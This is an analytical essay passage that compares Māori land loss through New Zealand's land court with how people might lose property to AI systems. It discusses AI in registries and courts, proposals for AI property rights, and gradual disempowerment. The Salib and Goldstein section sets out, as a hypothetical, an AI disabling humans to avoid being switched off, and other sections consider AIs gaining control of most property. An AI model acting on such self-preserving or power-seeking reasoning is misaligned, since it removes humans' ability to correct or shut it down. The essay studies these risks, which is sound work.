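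Elsewhere in India, computerisation seems to have changed the records themselves. The People's Archive of Rural India reported that a receipt listed one family's 52 acres and 52 hundredths as 52 acres and 5 hundredths. Somebody had apparently dropped a digit, and the family lost nearly half an acre on paper. Another villager said that whole plots had disappeared from land his group owned jointly. There are more serious allegations in Andhra Pradesh, where fraud and unannounced changes in the digital records wiped out the ownership of tribal farmers and of Dalits, the people at the bottom of the caste system, according to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Andhra's Land Digitisation Crisis* (2025). These journalists' reports of particular cases show that an owner may learn of a change only after officials have made it, but they don't show how often such losses happen.

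Brazil's rural environmental register (CAR) shows how a record can become important to owners even if nobody meant it to prove ownership. The 2012 Forest Code requires landholders to declare their own boundaries so that the government can monitor deforestation. Camara Neto, Espindola and colleagues (*Land use transformations and tenure conflicts in the Cerrado-Caatinga frontier*) analysed 310,657 registrations in the state of Piauí to find which parts were reliable enough for enforcement. They note that the register was never a land tenure document, but that public banks now lend to farmers only if they comply with it. Other researchers have linked it to fraud and land grabbing in the Amazon. A false declaration gives no legal title, but it can help the person who made it to borrow, while a rival with an older claim has to contest it.

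The word "only" in the premise about registers is therefore too strong, because rights can survive outside a register, as customary title does in New Zealand. In 2026 the New Zealand Court of Appeal considered whether twelve hapū and a trust could claim customary land beside the Waikato River despite the guarantee the register gives owners. But people with unregistered rights usually have to find the money to prove them, while a registered owner can wait to be sued.

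### Whether AI would make procedures fairer

Digital records are easiest to use for people who already have advantages. In Andhra Pradesh, according to 1619 Education, local officials and other well-placed people can readily open the land records, while tribal farmers struggle to get a phone signal. Lakshman Rao is one of the few people in his village who can read English and navigate the system. *The Rhetoric and Reality of Transparency*, a paper on open government data, warns more broadly that publishing land information may weaken poorer groups' claims instead of strengthening them.

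AI could also remove some of this disadvantage. In June 2026 Garfield, a British law firm built on AI, won a court case over an unpaid debt. The solicitors' regulator had approved the firm a year earlier, according to Computer Weekly's *Artificial intelligence-based law firm wins in court* (2026). Ordinary lawyers might have cost the client more than the debt was worth, according to Andersen's *AI-tjänst bakom historisk domstolstvist* (2026). The software prepared the case, and a barrister argued it because AI could not plead in court.

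Māori owners would have benefited from similar help. At Taihape, attending hearings probably cost them far more than surveys did. An AI agent that could follow a case, answer rival claims and report back would have let most families stay at home with their gardens and sheep. If everybody had an equally good agent, the premise about procedures would be much weaker.

Garfield's client was a creditor, though. Cheap legal work helps people enforce debts as well as resist them, and creditors were one of the main threats to the owners of Heretaunga. A storekeeper who can sue over a £5 debt at almost no cost has less reason to let it go. Whether cheaper legal work protects owners on balance depends on whether they more often bring claims or defend against them.

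The quality of a person's agent matters too. Suppose the agent is slightly weaker than the agents it deals with, and costs him an illustrative 2 per cent of his wealth each time it sells one asset to buy another. After 35 exchanges he would have about half of what an evenly matched agent would have kept for him. No single deal would look unfair enough for a judge to cancel. New Zealand's trust commissioners, who checked bargains one at a time, would probably have approved all 35.

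### Loss without seizure

New Zealand's history is strong evidence that a people can lose most of its land through sales and debts, although confiscation and public works contributed. The evidence on inheritance is weaker, because succession fragmented the titles but left the land in Māori hands. Money and company shares are much easier to divide than a farm, so succession would not harm most modern wealth in the same way.

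Many people today also hold their property in a better form than an undivided share in a block. A family that owns a house can live in it, let it or borrow against it. A small shareholding in a company is closer to a share under a memorial, because it isn't tied to any particular building or machine and gives its owner almost no say. But it can pay a dividend, which makes it easier to keep.

People with secure titles could still have to sell if their other income disappeared. Someone whose job went to an AI system might sell shares or a house to pay for food and rent. Taxes could add to the pressure. If AI companies bid up the price of land for data centres or power plants, a property tax based on market value would rise for everyone nearby, including owners whose income had not changed. New Zealand's councils similarly demanded rates from Māori owners whose land earned nothing.

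### AI in registries and courts

HM Land Registry, which keeps the land register for England and Wales, has already automated some routine work. In *How we're modernising our digital services to deliver faster land registration* (2025), it reported that it had fully automated several simple kinds of change, such as removing a dead owner's name, and had automatically processed 30,000 applications to add further charges to titles in a year. In its *Business Plan 2026+* (2026), it promises to automate residential mortgage applications in 2026/27, leaving staff to deal with complex cases. According to Legal Futures' *Land Registry "will automate all simple requests" by 2035*, it expects to have automated almost all simple requests to change the register by that year.

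Much of this automation follows fixed rules and need not involve AI, but the Registry does use a large language model to collect local land charges, which are restrictions and debts that councils attach to property. HM Land Registry's *Transforming local land charges migrations with AI* (2026) describes how the model and a text-recognition program extracted the records of Newham, a London borough. The agency had expected the job to take 20 people three months, but four people finished it in four weeks. Every batch passed its quality checks the first time, and a separate team checked the results. The agency was still working on handwritten and badly scanned documents, which are likely to be harder.

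These are clerical jobs, and officials still decide disputes about ownership, but clerical work can affect who owns land. The Assets Company won its case in 1905 relying partly on documents that the Court's staff had backdated. An overlooked charge could leave a buyer with a debt he did not know about, and an invented one could stop an owner from selling. The checks at Newham are good evidence that a careful agency can use AI without making such mistakes. They don't show what would happen if an agency trusted the software and stopped paying people to check it.

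Some judges in California are also testing an AI assistant, and the people whose cases they hear will not know whether the judge has used it, according to *Jueces de California están probando un nuevo asistente judicial con inteligencia artificial* (Mihalovich and Johnson, 2026). In August 2026, Reason's *Judge's Allegedly "Relying Wholly" on AI in Order Is Covered by Judicial Immunity* (2026) reported a ruling that nobody could sue a judge for allegedly relying wholly on AI in an order. This immunity normally protects the judge and not the decision, so a losing party may still be able to appeal. But people who don't know that a judge used AI cannot easily object to it. Fenton took the small number of requests for rehearings as a sign that Māori were satisfied, and a court administrator could make the same mistake if few people object to AI.

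So AI has entered registries and courts, but it does not run them. The premise is only that it may. The Registry's plans for 2035 make this fairly plausible for routine transactions, but it is still a guess for contested cases.

### Would AI owners protect everyone's property?

Guive Assadi argues in *The case for AI property rights* (2026) that people would be safer if AI systems could own property. He works for Mechanize, a company that sells training environments to AI developers. He would let future systems with lasting goals of their own, but not today's models, earn wages, make contracts and hold land or shares.

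Assadi starts from the fact that strong groups often leave weaker groups' property alone. Alaska's private wealth is about $1 trillion, and the other 49 American states could change the constitution and take it. Assadi thinks they are deterred mainly by the effect on other owners, more than by the law or the Alaskans' ability to fight. Every other owner would wonder who was next, and people who expect to lose their property stop working and investing. He points to Soviet Russia between 1918 and 1921, when the government confiscated land and factories and, by his figures, industrial output fell by 80 per cent.

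AIs that owned property would have the same reason to leave human property alone, even if they no longer needed human workers. Assadi expects many AIs of different abilities. If the strongest took everything from people who had stopped being useful, the weaker ones would expect the same treatment once newer models overtook them.

In *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights*, an interview for a podcast on AI risk, Daniel Filan suggested that AIs could agree to protect the property of everyone who still did useful work and nobody else. Assadi answered that no AI could be sure of staying useful, so none should want a rule that would let others take its savings when it "retired".

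New Zealand seems at first to be a counterexample. Between the 1860s and the early 1900s, Parliament made settlers' titles steadily more secure while Māori lost most of their land, and settlers kept buying throughout. They had little reason to fear losing their own land in the same way, because the laws that exposed Māori land to loss applied to land that came from Māori custom, and a settler could not become a Māori customary owner.

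An AI might well become obsolete, so this difference supports Assadi's argument. If AIs divided owners into the useful and the useless, any AI could later be classed as useless. But if they divided owners into humans and AIs, no AI could end up in the excluded group, just as no settler could. Assadi doubts that AIs would form a single group against all humans. He expects mixed groups of people and AIs, and thinks that denying AIs any rights would be the surest way to unite them against humans. In New Zealand, settlers and Māori had different laws, languages and political rights from the start, which made it easy to write separate rules for them. AIs that had spent decades working inside human companies might not be so separate from people.

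He also treats a shared system of property as a protection. He considers the colonisation of Tasmania the clearest case in which taking everything from a weaker people was arguably rational, and thinks it was possible partly because Tasmanians and Europeans did not start out in the same system. Māori and settlers also started out in different systems. Parliament brought Māori into the settlers' system from 1865, but the titles they received made their land easier to buy. A shared system protects the weaker party only if that party holds its property in a form it can defend.

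Assadi could fairly reply that he is writing about violent seizure and that the Court's titles led mostly to sales, but that leaves open whether people could lose their property lawfully. He expects AIs to earn higher wages than people, invest them, and end up controlling most property whatever people do. He puts the risk of something like human extinction or enslavement at 5 to 10 per cent if AIs have property rights, and perhaps twice that if they don't. People could lose nearly all their land without either happening.

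Assadi's discussion of American Indians comes closer to the New Zealand case. Thomas Jefferson wanted to persuade tribes to take up modern farming and sell most of their land, since farmers needed less of it than hunters. Assadi calls this a "semi-coerced sale" and considers it economically rational, though not necessarily just. He thinks Andrew Jackson's later policy of driving tribes out was irrational, because it taught other tribes that the United States would not keep its agreements. If this is right, fear of weakening property rights in general restrains people from open theft much more than from hard bargains, so a government that wanted Māori land had good reason to prefer a hard bargain.

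### Gains from trade

In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (*Virginia Law Review*, 2026), the law professor Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein reach a similar proposal by another route. They begin with an AI that is as capable as a person and has goals its owner does not share. Legally, the AI is the property of a company, which will want to switch it off or reprogram it. The AI therefore does best by disabling the humans before they can act, and the humans do best by disabling the AI. Both would be better off at peace, but neither can trust the other to keep it, a situation game theorists call a prisoner's dilemma.

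Salib and Goldstein propose that people and AIs make small, enforceable contracts, because if one side broke a grand promise of peace, nobody would be left to sue. A person might, for example, give an AI some computing power in return for a cancer drug. Each side would get something it valued more than what it gave up, and both would expect many more such deals. Over time, the gains from trade would become worth more than a victory over the other side. AIs would also need property rights, to keep what they earned, and the right to sue over wrongs.

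They don't think trade must stop when AIs become better than people at everything. An AI's time might be so valuable that it would still pay people to do less valuable jobs. Economists call this comparative advantage, and it gives both sides a reason to trade. But the pay might not cover a person's food and rent.

New Zealand's history gives reason to doubt grand promises, because nobody could hold the Crown to the Treaty of Waitangi, or to its promise of self-government in Te Urewera, while it was buying the land.

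The history is less encouraging about small contracts. As the sale of undivided shares showed, a deal that benefits both signatories can harm people who did not sign it. If AI systems bought houses or farms one at a time, every seller might be satisfied with the price, while the people who remained might lose their shops, schools and political influence. Salib and Goldstein want to prevent catastrophic violence, and trade might do so even as AI systems came to own a steadily larger share of property.

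A commenter in an online discussion of *AI Rights for Human Safety* accepts that AIs might own almost everything, but argues that people could still live well on a small share of an enormous total. The commenter compares people to South Korea and AIs to the United States, since South Korea became wealthy through trade without catching up with the much richer country. This is the best reply to anyone who finds the loss of property alarming in itself, but whether it holds depends on what people would need to buy.

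### Why owning capital may not be enough

Beren Millidge expects people to get richer and still lose their economic position. He compares humanity to the landowning aristocracy at the beginning of the Industrial Revolution. Aristocrats owned most of the capital and controlled politics, yet within 100 to 200 years they had become a minor force, in many countries without violence. Much of the new wealth came from factories and railways, not farmland, and went to newcomers who understood the new industries better. Landowners could not easily invest in every promising new firm, and they could not charge each industrialist the most he could pay because they did not know how much a site was worth to him.

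Millidge argues that the same would happen to people who owned all the capital at the start of an AI economy. AI systems that could trade on their own account would keep a little of the value they created and reinvest it. Even if they kept only 1 per cent each time, the human share of ownership would shrink. He thinks established owners have usually captured less than half of the new value in periods of rapid growth.

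The share of the economy that people keep depends heavily on the rate of leakage. Suppose people start out owning the whole economy, it doubles ten times, and AI owners take half the growth on people's capital and keep all the growth on their own. Human wealth then grows by half with each doubling. After ten doublings, people are about 58 times as rich as before but own less than 6 per cent of the economy. If AI owners had taken only 1 per cent of the growth on people's capital, people would still own about 95 per cent.

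This is a very different kind of loss from the one Māori suffered. They ended up with a small fraction of their original land, while people in this example have far more wealth than before. The South Korean comparison fits the example well if people mostly want medicine, entertainment and manufactured goods, because the supply of these can grow with the economy.

The supply of land cannot grow. People with 6 per cent of the wealth could not outbid AI owners for most of it if those owners wanted it too, and the same applies to anything else whose supply grows slowly, perhaps including energy. Millidge makes the related point that human survival would depend partly on how far people and AIs wanted the same resources. People with a shrinking share of a growing economy could therefore still end up with something like the New Zealand result, selling houses and farmland at very high prices and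 being unable to buy them back.

He also thinks that owners would lose control before they lost ownership. Shareholders already find it hard to supervise managers, who know far more about the business. If AI systems ran companies faster than people could follow, shareholders might have little more practical power than the hapū had over the ten owners named on a certificate. Unlike most hapū members, shareholders would still have legal rights against their managers, but those rights are hard to use if they don't understand what the managers have done.

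Millidge's remedy conflicts with the other two proposals. He wants people to prevent AI populations from becoming able to trade, copy themselves and support themselves without human control, whereas Assadi, Salib and Goldstein want AIs to own property so that they have a reason to keep the peace. Under present law an AI owns nothing, so any property that people lost to it would go to the companies and people who controlled it. That could make some people extremely rich at the expense of others, but the property would stay in human hands. If AIs had property rights, they could buy property for themselves. This might make violence less likely, but it would also remove an obstacle to people lawfully losing their property to AIs, and supporters of the proposal would need to address that risk.

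### Where the comparison is weak

The Court is a convenient example for anyone who wants to warn about human property in registers run by AI systems. Boast (2017), in *Māori Land and Land Tenure in New Zealand*, describes the literature on the Court as extensive and nearly all very critical. Fiji would suggest a much more hopeful precedent, because a colonial inquiry into title there left most of the land with Fijians.

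Unlike Māori customary land, most valuable property in rich countries is already recorded by a register, bank or company, so a homeowner in England faces nothing like the Court's conversion of customary title. But changing the format of records can create new errors even when owners already have documents, as the Indian cases show, and lenders can start to rely on a different record, as they did with the Brazilian register. People who hold land by custom or without papers would be in much more danger than the homeowner.

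Māori land loss also depended on a state that wanted the land and could change the law to get it. Processing applications or drafting judgments would not be enough for AI systems or their owners to gain property this way. A government would also have to want them to have it. This could happen, since governments want investment and tax revenue, much as ministers in the 1890s wanted farms for settlers. A government that relied on AI companies for most of its revenue could favour them over homeowners whose land they wanted. For now this is speculation, and a government could just as easily tax the companies and pay the homeowners.

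People also still write the law. Māori had no seats in the Parliament that created the Court and only four from 1867, so they could petition and boycott but could not outvote the settlers. Indian farmers have much more power over their land records. The Wire reports that Dharani, Telangana state's land registry portal, became an election issue after complaints that errors had harmed many farmers, and that opposition parties promised to shut it down. Millidge himself expects human political power to outlast human economic power, and thinks welfare states would probably pass on some of the new wealth. Voters could require human checks on registers, limit the sale of homes or tax AI profits, and unlike the Māori members of the 1870s, they would not be a small minority.

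This is the strongest objection to the argument, but *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) gives a reason to doubt that it will always hold. The paper argues that people influence economies, cultures and states partly by voting and choosing what to buy, and partly because those systems need human workers and human thought. As AI replaces people in more of these roles, both kinds of influence could weaken, even if no AI tried to take power. A government that needed fewer soldiers, officials and taxpayers would have less reason to listen to its citizens, and might find it easier to ignore or restrict their votes.

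Their argument is a forecast. The Telangana campaign took place, but it is compatible with that forecast because Indian politicians still need farmers' votes. In New Zealand the government bargained with the King Country's leaders while it needed their agreement to a railway, but it could ignore them once the Court's titles let it buy from one owner at a time.
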